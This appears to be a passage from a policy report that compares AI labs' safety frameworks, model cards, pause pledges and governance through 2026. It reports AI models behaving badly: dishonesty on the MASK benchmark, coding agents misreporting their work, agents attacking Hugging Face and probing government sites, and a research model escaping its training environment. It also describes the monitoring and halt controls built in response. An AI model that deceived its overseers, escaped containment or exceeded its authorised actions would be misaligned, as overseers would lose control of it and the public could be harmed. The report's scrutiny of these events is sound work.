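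xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date August 20, six weeks after the launch and the same day as the new framework. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so it is hard to call the delay a clear breach. For those six weeks, though, customers were using what xAI described as the smartest AI in the world, and nobody outside the company could check how it had behaved in safety tests.

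### Grok Code Fast 1: over the line within a week

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated August 26, covers a fast and cheap model for writing software. It reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. xAI released the model even though the new framework, published six days before the model card, required a rate below 50%.

The company gave three reasons for not being worried:

- The model was weaker than Grok 4 at everything that might help someone build a weapon or hack a computer, so xAI thought the overall risk was low.
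- The high rate might partly come from safety training, which taught the model to answer every question that did not show a clear intent to do harm.
- xAI did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so lies in conversation mattered less.

The first reason is somewhat persuasive for misuse, but the honesty threshold was meant to guard against loss of control. The third is in tension with xAI's explanation, in the same card, that it ran most of its usual tests because customers could use the model for general chat. Honesty also matters in coding, because a coding agent edits files and runs commands, often with nobody watching each step, and the person in charge relies on its account of what it did.

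Stein-Perlman noticed the result and added it to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, noting that xAI had not directly acknowledged the violation. The Information then reported that xAI had broken its own policy, and quoted his concern that the company was "trying to do so quietly". That is a little harsh, since xAI published the number itself. But the card does not mention the threshold, so only readers who knew the framework would see the problem.

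xAI could have pointed to an exception. The framework allowed that, for some types of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. The company did not invoke it in the card. If the exception does cover this case, it is hard to think of a result that would have stopped a release, and the threshold was closer to a guideline.

A similar problem came up the next month. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a model that can reason before answering or skip that step to save time. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without. The model passed only with reasoning, but customers could use either mode.

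xAI's framework sets two numerical thresholds, which leaves most of what the company measures to its discretion. Some of the results for Grok Code Fast 1 had no threshold. The model complied with 17% of malicious multi-step tasks in one test, and attackers diverted it from its assigned job 26.9% of the time in another. It refused every request in xAI's own set of plainly harmful questions, even when testers tried to trick it.

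### Later Grok models: fuller cards, no visible threshold

xAI's reporting has improved since Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes filters against questions about weapons, self-harm and the sexual abuse of children. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) records that outside evaluators tested how the model refused harmful requests, although they worked on an early snapshot and not the finished product. The company now tells the public, on xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, that it publishes a detailed card for each frontier model. It does not promise to do so by release day.

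SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, noted that no model card came with it. The company's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated July 14. A six-day delay is far better than a six-week one, and it did not break the company's promise, which set no deadline. Since January, SB 53 has required some disclosure by the time of release, but whether the delay complied with that law is a separate question.

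xAI published a model card for Grok 4.6 the day it announced the model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) are both dated August 12. The card is about forty pages long and much more detailed than the six-page card for Grok Code Fast 1, though roughly half of it covers the model's ability in coding, office work and engineering. Five days later, xAI corrected several results, including those for honesty and self-harm.

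In the section on biology, SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 scored below the safety thresholds in its framework and cites the June 2026 version for their definition, but that version contains no such figures. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses. That is about three times the average for human experts, which xAI's card for Grok Code Fast 1 gives as 22.1%. Readers need the threshold figures to check whether a score that high falls below them.

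In xAI's defence, answering questions about virology is different from guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work, and the company took these measurements with the safeguards off. With them on, Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in xAI's own biology and chemistry sets. Standard attempts to trick it succeeded 0.04% of the time, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, although on another public set of such attempts the rate rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. These results suggest good safeguards, but they do not show what level of ability would make xAI hold a model back.

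The honesty score is also hard to compare with earlier ones. Grok 4.6 was dishonest 1.9% of the time on MASK, but xAI had changed the test so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. The change is sensible in principle, but nobody can tell how much of the fall from 71.9% comes from a more honest model and how much from the new scoring. xAI could settle this by publishing scores from both versions of the test.

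xAI ran a more useful honesty test on Grok 4.5 that checked whether the model claimed to have done work it had not done. This behavior is close to the danger that Grok Code Fast 1 raised. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, well ahead of the competitors xAI tested. The test does not appear in the card for Grok 4.6.

A model card describes only the version that the company tested, and Grok 4.6 changed after release while keeping its name. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested the model on disguised requests for dangerous help and on routine research that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. The version xAI was serving by then did much better than versions of Grok 4.6 that LatchBio had tested earlier, and had the best combined result of any model it had tested, which is good news about xAI's safeguards.

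xAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the company called its safeguards the best calibrated it had made. It claimed record results at blocking malicious biology and hacking requests, as reported by Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. LatchBio designed the biology test, but the hacking test is xAI's own.

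### Late reports and disputed judgments at the other three

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a model card 22 days later. The first version was short and left out most of what an outsider would need to check the model against Google's framework, though Google later published a fuller report. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it documents models fully when they become generally available. But within days of the release, it had made the experimental version free to everyone, so the label did little to limit how many people used it.

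Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including some by outside testers. As with Grok 4, the dispute was over whether the public could see the results in time.

OpenAI has had longer delays than either. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its system card in August, 87 days later, about twice the wait for Grok 4's card, though it had given a short summary of its risk ratings at launch. In February 2025 it released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, 23 days before the tool's card. That April it released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That may have been accurate, but it shows that whether a model gets a card can depend on how the company itself uses the term "frontier".

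Outside testers have also had little time. METR tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025 and reported that the testing took place in a relatively short time and with only simple tools. A rushed test can miss abilities that customers will find within weeks, because people get more out of a model as they learn how to use it.

The closest parallel to Grok Code Fast 1 is OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, also a coding model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework when it released the model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently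 for long periods.

In both cases a company released a coding model and interpreted its own rules leniently. xAI's breach is easier to establish because the company had committed to a specific number. This is an argument for numerical commitments, though it also gives companies a reason to avoid making them.

Anthropic has been the most punctual of the four companies. It published the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, the day it released the model, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. The 232-page card covers capabilities, safety, the model's behaviour and checks against Anthropic's framework. The disputes at Anthropic are mostly about how it interprets or changes its rules.

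In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. The standard no longer required Anthropic to stop certain insiders, such as sophisticated employees with access to the relevant systems, from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic disclosed the change in its published list of revisions, and the release complied with the narrower standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, criticised the change and its timing.

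The same release also shows a framework working as intended. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI made a similar decision with GPT-5 in August 2025. Because the test results were uncertain, both companies accepted that they would spend more and wrongly refuse some customers.

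Anthropic faced a harder judgment in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. One of its thresholds concerned AI that could fully do the job of a junior researcher at the company. The model did so well on the automated tests for this that they no longer gave useful evidence, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. Asking people who use the model every day is sensible, but the sample was small and everyone in it worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

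### What none of the four provides

No company in this comparison needs an independent reviewer to agree with its safety evaluations before it releases a model. Outsiders run tests, and some publish critical results, but the company usually chooses the testers, decides which version they see and for how long, and interprets the results. When SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6, it reported that they had confirmed its findings on the model's hacking ability, but it did not name them or publish their reports.

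An independent reviewer would be useful even if every company were honest. Someone has to decide whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, whether a virology score of 67% is alarming, and whether 16 opinions are enough. Staff who have worked for months on a product that competitors are about to overtake are badly placed to make those decisions alone.

The frameworks are also weaker on the period before release. Companies often use a new model internally for weeks or months, and it may be writing their code by then. Someone planning an attack cannot use the model at that stage, but a model that deceives its supervisors could already do damage. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extends its reviews to some large internal deployments, and xAI promised a review in December 2025. xAI's June 2026 framework makes a completed evaluation a condition of public release but no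 longer includes the specific promise about internal use.

Finally, the companies are running out of tests that are hard enough for new models. Anthropic's automated tests of research ability were too easy for Opus 4.6, and Grok 4.6 scores far above the expert average in virology. A test that nearly every new model passes can no longer show which one is dangerous, so the companies rely on judgment instead, at the stage when their leaders say the risks are growing fastest.

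### Reports on release day

The table compares how the four companies documented some of their recent releases. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it shows recent practice but does not cover their newest models (GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, respectively).

| Model | Released | Was a report out that day? | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | Yes | Dangerous capabilities, deception, safeguards for biology, and tests by outside groups |
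| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | Yes | A short model card, with a separate report on Google's Critical Capability Levels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | April 16, 2026 | Yes | Capabilities, safety, alignment, the model's welfare, and checks against Anthropic's framework |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | July 8, 2026 | No, six days later | Capabilities, hacking, biology and chemistry, refusals, self-harm and honesty |
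| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | August 12, 2026 | Yes, with corrections five days later | Much the same as Grok 4.5, with more tests of hacking, biology and resistance to tricks |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | September 21, 2026 | Not confirmed | The launch announcement included claims about refusing dangerous biology and hacking requests |

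## Promises to pause or slow down

A company that finds a dangerous ability in a new model can add safeguards or take the more expensive option of stopping training or release. Companies have promised to stop in different ways. A unilateral pause pledge is a promise to stop at a danger threshold regardless of what competitors do. A conditional pause is a stated willingness to stop only if competitors stop too, usually with some way to check that they have. In 2026 the four leaders also began talking about "pacing" AI, which means developing it more slowly without halting.

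Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all loosened their written pledges between 2024 and early 2026. On a single day in September 2026, the leaders of all four companies backed slower AI development.

### How three companies loosened their pledges

| Company | Earlier clause | Later clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: "pause the scaling" of models, delay their release, or both, whenever safeguards fall behind | February 2026: delay if Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant |
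| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing a model if its risk stays above High even with safeguards | April 2025: halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but possibly relax requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put release or development on hold, or take other precautions, if a model reaches a warning level before safeguards are ready | February 2025: release only after a review, with some safeguards depending on whether other companies adopt similar ones |
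| xAI | No pledge of its own to stop training | Conditions for release only |

Anthropic's pledge was the clearest. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, sorted models into levels of danger, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling germs, and required certain safeguards at each level. For example, if tests during training showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic's security was too weak to stop thieves from copying the model, Anthropic had to stop training until its security improved. This applied even if OpenAI released a similar model in the meantime.

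The pledge always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version went further, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

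Version 3.0, from February 2026, nearly made that exception the rule. Anthropic now separates the precautions it will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and puts the most demanding in the second group. It would still delay a model if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, the company promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

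Because both conditions must be met, the clause does not require Anthropic to delay if it believes it is in second place, however dangerous its model is. When several companies are only a few months apart, each can honestly doubt that it is in the lead.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors pushed ahead. The company's other reasons were that tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, that governments had not followed the companies' promises with binding rules, and that no company could protect its models against the best foreign spies without government help.

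Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what the models could do. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument has some merit. If Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, a pause that hands them its customers could make the world less safe. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it promised to stop anyway. By 2026, Anthropic had far more to lose by stopping, and hopes that others would make equally strict promises had mostly not been met.

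A strict pledge can also distort the tests it depends on. If a certain result would halt a company's most valuable project, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the test showed something else. The 16 employees whose survey answers Anthropic relied on for Claude Opus 4.6 were exposed to this pressure. Removing the automatic halt reduces the pressure, but the same result would then no longer be certain to stop the project.

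In January 2026, Amodei wrote that the world was much closer to real danger than in 2023. The next month, Anthropic withdrew its main promise about what it would do in that situation. This does not show that Anthropic broke a promise, but the company weakened its commitment as Amodei's warning became more urgent.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has kept a clause about stopping development. The first version, from December 2023, allowed further work only on models whose risk was "High" or below once safeguards were in place. The 2025 version requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The newer version is looser because it makes an allowance for competitors' behaviour, on the reasoning that withholding a product does little good once an equally dangerous one is on the market. That is often true of a single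 release, but if every company adopts the same clause, the least careful one can lead the rest to loosen their standards.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI itself would judge whether the project's values qualified. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

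Google DeepMind's change attracted less attention, probably because its 2024 framework already allowed the company to respond to a missing safeguard by running more precise tests instead of stopping. In February 2025 Google dropped the reference to putting development on hold. It explained that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company uses them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This reasoning makes most sense for security, since protecting one company's model achieves little if thieves can steal an equivalent one elsewhere. It makes less sense for a model that might escape its developer's control, because one such model could be enough to cause harm.

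### xAI had little to withdraw

xAI has never published a promise of its own to stop training a model at a danger threshold. Its frameworks set conditions only for releasing one. xAI therefore had no pause pledge to drop, as Anthropic did, but this is no credit to it.

xAI did join the Seoul commitments, and their clause on stopping makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic's and Google's later clauses fit badly with it, although nobody can easily prove a breach while companies set their own thresholds. xAI's frameworks never turned the agreement into a rule about when training must stop.

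In the open letter of March 2023, Musk asked for a six-month pause only on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. He had registered xAI about two weeks earlier. xAI released its first chatbot that November, after the six months were over, and it was weaker than GPT-4. So xAI does not seem to have done what the letter opposed, but Musk was preparing to compete with other AI companies while asking them to pause.

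### Pausing only if others do

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. He said he thought so, and that a slower pace would give society time to catch up. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI also said they were willing to stop if competitors did.

Such a statement requires nothing of the speaker until its condition is met, so its value depends on how achievable that condition is. Hassabis's condition is very hard to meet, because a single company or country could prevent the pause by refusing to join.

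*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in early September Altman raised with OpenAI's staff the more modest possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. That would need agreement among a handful of companies, most of them in one country. Competition law could still be an obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back a product may look like a cartel.

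Amodei argued that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, because any longer slowdown would let Chinese projects move ahead. If the lead were nine months, for example, American companies could spend up to nine months on extra safety work before they needed an agreement with China.

The trigger is the vaguest part, since Hassabis did not name a test result or level of ability at which the pause should begin. Without one, each company can support a pause in principle and always argue that the time has not come. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible, which implies that the tools did not yet exist.

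Somebody would also have to check that everyone had stopped. Amodei compared an international limit on AI to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. But satellites can photograph missile silos, while a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Amodei proposed putting inspectors inside the companies, at least within democracies.

### September 12, 2026

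Amodei (2026) set out the proposal in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

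He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. Using them for that would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

The plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
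- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch the company but does not require it to slow down. The second and third steps involved slowing down, but they depended on others. Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

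The other leaders responded within nine hours, and Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recorded what each of them wrote.

Musk responded first, about an hour after the essay appeared. He quoted it on X and added "Dario is right". Berkowitz remarked that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which may be true of the recent ones but overlooks the 2023 letter. In his post, Musk did not specify which parts of the plan he accepted or make any promise about xAI.

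Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". He went further than Musk on the details. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he called outside evaluators with employee-like access a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition rules before dealing with safety, an important concession because these were two of the best excuses for doing nothing.

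Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though "the details need working through". Berkowitz gives his titles as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Neither Pichai nor Google as a company joined the statement, so it is safest to read it as Hassabis's own opinion.

That night, David Sacks, a former Trump official and a critic of the slowdown, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the statements were a bid for rules that favoured them, or an election-season trick. The test is fair, despite his hostility to the idea.

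### What each company did next

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Began with a team from METR in October | Promised by Altman; start not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Training | Delayed the start of its next model by at least six weeks | Paused its most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | No pause confirmed | No pause confirmed |
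| Models | Released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28; GPT-6.2 Astra was public by December | Gemini 4 was public by December | Released Grok 4.7 on September 21 |
| Share offering | Went public on November 19 | Ruled one out for 2026 | Parent company already listed | Parent company went public in June |

The releases alone do not contradict what the leaders endorsed, because Amodei's plan allowed companies to keep training and selling models. Grok 4.7 came nine days after Musk said "Dario is right", and xAI may have finished most of the work before then. It is more telling that xAI showed no sign of slowing down afterward. Musk could have announced evaluators, a delay or longer testing without waiting for anyone else. The same is true of Google, though Hassabis had less power to make that decision.

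Leicht (2026) argued in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the problem with pacing was that no one knew what it meant or how to carry it out. Suppose a company had planned to release a model every three months and decided to release one every four. Outsiders who had never seen the plan could not tell that the company had slowed down. A company that had changed nothing could also claim to have slowed down, and nobody could refute it.

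At the end of September, the White House secured another voluntary agreement, in which six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Musk, Amodei, Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the executives at the meeting, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which supports the first step of Amodei's plan, but the accord did little for the second. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

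President Trump had already told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Amodei's second step needed government support, so for the time being each company could slow down only as much as it was willing to on its own.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI had already stopped some of its training before the September statements. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The pause OpenAI announced that day lasted two weeks and covered some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July, the month of the Hugging Face attack.

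The second pause was broader. On September 20 a research model found a gap in the filters around its training environment and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with access to outside tools. ChatGPT and the models that other businesses rent from OpenAI kept running as normal.

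The public learned of this on September 25. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. Training restarted on October 1, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November. By then it had cut its frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also introduced a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

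OpenAI paused without any agreement from its competitors, and xAI released Grok 4.7 the day after the pause began. This suggests that a company in a close race can stop alone. OpenAI's framework makes the most explicit allowance for competitors' behaviour, but the company did not use that allowance as a reason to continue.

But the pause was a response to an accident, and OpenAI had to repair the leak in any case. A pause pledge is harder to keep, because the company must stop over a test result, before anything has gone wrong and while the product seems to be working. OpenAI came closer to that with GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, it held the model back even though its annual developer conference was the next day, because, in the words of its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported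 that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

### Anthropic's evaluators and its six-week delay

Anthropic carried out its one firm promise within about a month. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

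The arrangement produced its first results in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, particularly for a company trying to slow a race, but readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. The public at least knows about the removal, because METR had kept the right to disclose it and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

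Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not. METR has too few staff, Gyges wrote, and some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR itself acknowledges. Above all, METR has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take away. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to avoid oversight, since it gives outsiders far more access than before. But Gyges is right about power, because METR can describe a problem but cannot make Anthropic stop.

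On November 30 Amodei announced two measures that involved going more slowly. One was that Anthropic had put off the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. He said the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

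Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. The wait is meant to slow AI that improves AI by leaving time to examine each model before it helps build the next. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one its leader thinks everyone should adopt. Amodei could reply that Anthropic would lose its lead if it waited much longer than its competitors. The company made the same argument in February against pausing alone.

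The new wait came three weeks after the release of Claude Fable 5.2, so it did not apply to that model.

### How much did slowing down cost?

A company gives up nothing by agreeing with an essay or signing an accord that leaves companies to police themselves. A useful way to judge its other promises is by what it gave up that a competitor could have taken.

By that measure, Anthropic's six-week delay is probably the biggest sacrifice any of the four companies has made. Amodei called it very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap between two companies is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. During the delay Anthropic can still use its chips to serve customers, improve its existing models or study their safety, so it would not waste the roughly $1.7 billion it pays for six weeks of SpaceX's Colossus data centre. A company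 with more demand than capacity may lose rather little by delaying one training run.

OpenAI's pauses totaled a little under four weeks, and the first covered only part of its training. The company also decided not to restart the training run from which the model had escaped, so it lost whatever it had spent on that run. OpenAI had been short of computing power in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Pausing some training may have freed chips for paying customers, which would have offset part of the loss.

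Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 looked costly. He said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He gave this explanation in an interview the day before Amodei's essay came out, so the essay did not prompt it. Private investors were still willing to provide billions of dollars, so OpenAI could wait. A private company does have more freedom to pause, because it does not have to explain a missed launch to thousands of shareholders.

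Anthropic, by contrast, listed its shares two months after calling for a slowdown. This is not hypocritical in itself, but public shareholders could make the next delay harder. Parekh, citing Reuters, wrote that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the training delay. That is mildly reassuring, but one morning's price is weak evidence, and investors may have liked other things in the announcement.

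Some critics consider even the costly steps far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the November essay a step in the right direction but argued that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement, and to resume slowly only if the talks fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to set an example of safety that is itself "woefully inadequate".

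The disagreement is mostly about how hard the technical problem is. If a year or two of extra work would make the risk very small, as Amodei hopes, delays of weeks are a reasonable start and could grow, but they hardly matter if the work needs decades.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but writes in the same sentence that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on what competitors do, so in one respect it is stronger than anything in Anthropic's current framework. But it depends on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 pledge depended on test results and missing safeguards, which outsiders could at least ask about. Amodei has not said what evidence would change the leaders' minds.

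## Safety staff, dissent and who can stop a release

Amodei's promise to stop leaves the decision to Anthropic's leaders, and people who have spent years and billions of dollars on a model may be slow to accept that it is dangerous. A company is therefore safer if somebody besides its leaders can block a release and if employees can object without losing their jobs.

### Who decides

| Company | Who reviews the safety evidence | Who makes the decision | Who else could stop a release |
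|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer and the chief executive together | The board, most of which a separate trust elects |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff | The company's leadership, which can overrule the group | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | No named person or body | Presumably Musk | No named person or body |

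The entry for Anthropic follows the October 2024 version of its framework. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who later defended dropping the pause pledge, became Responsible Scaling Officer that year. He may well be careful, but an officer with less at stake in Anthropic's success would be a stronger check on the company. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they can influence a release only through the directors they choose.

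In 2025, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, OpenAI's head of preparedness for catastrophic risks, left that job to become an intern on a healthcare team, and OpenAI put all governance of those risks under its advisory group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. But the group only advises, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute recommended in July 2026 that OpenAI remove that power.

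The board's committee is a more independent check. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns, and Altman gave up his own seat on it. This is the clearest formal power to delay a release that anyone outside management holds at any of the four companies. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, though, its head of safety systems gave the public explanation, which suggests that safety staff inside the company also had real influence.

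The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the wishes of executives. Part of the problem is size. It is unclear whether Google's leaders could release a Gemini model that Hassabis wanted to hold back.

The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, or of a procedure connecting a failed threshold to a release decision. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though it missed the honesty threshold, which is consistent with the lack of such a procedure. However, the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, four weeks before xAI's current framework took effect, and xAI had not answered its survey. The current framework makes a completed evaluation a condition of release.

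xAI's directors also have less of a legal duty to consider the public than they once did. The company became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with a stated purpose of creating a positive impact on society. It ended that status in May 2024, the month it signed the Seoul commitments, yet it still described itself to a court as a benefit corporation a year later.

### Safety teams and the people who left them

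OpenAI made the most specific promise about safety staff. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

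People who knew its work told reporters that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle this. If the reports are right, OpenAI clearly fell short of an unusually measurable promise.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that roughly half of the company's staff working on the long-term safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left. He suspected that many of them shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AGI and not ready for the consequences. OpenAI closed two more teams with related purposes, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. Some members of these teams moved to other jobs in the company, so their work may have continued.

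xAI's departures came faster. By February 11, 2026, six of its twelve co-founders had left, five of them within a year. Jimmy Ba, who had led both research and safety, announced his exit that week. Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, also left that winter. Nolan noted that the reasons were unclear and that one co-founder had gone because of his health. Musk's explanation was a restructuring to "improve speed of execution".

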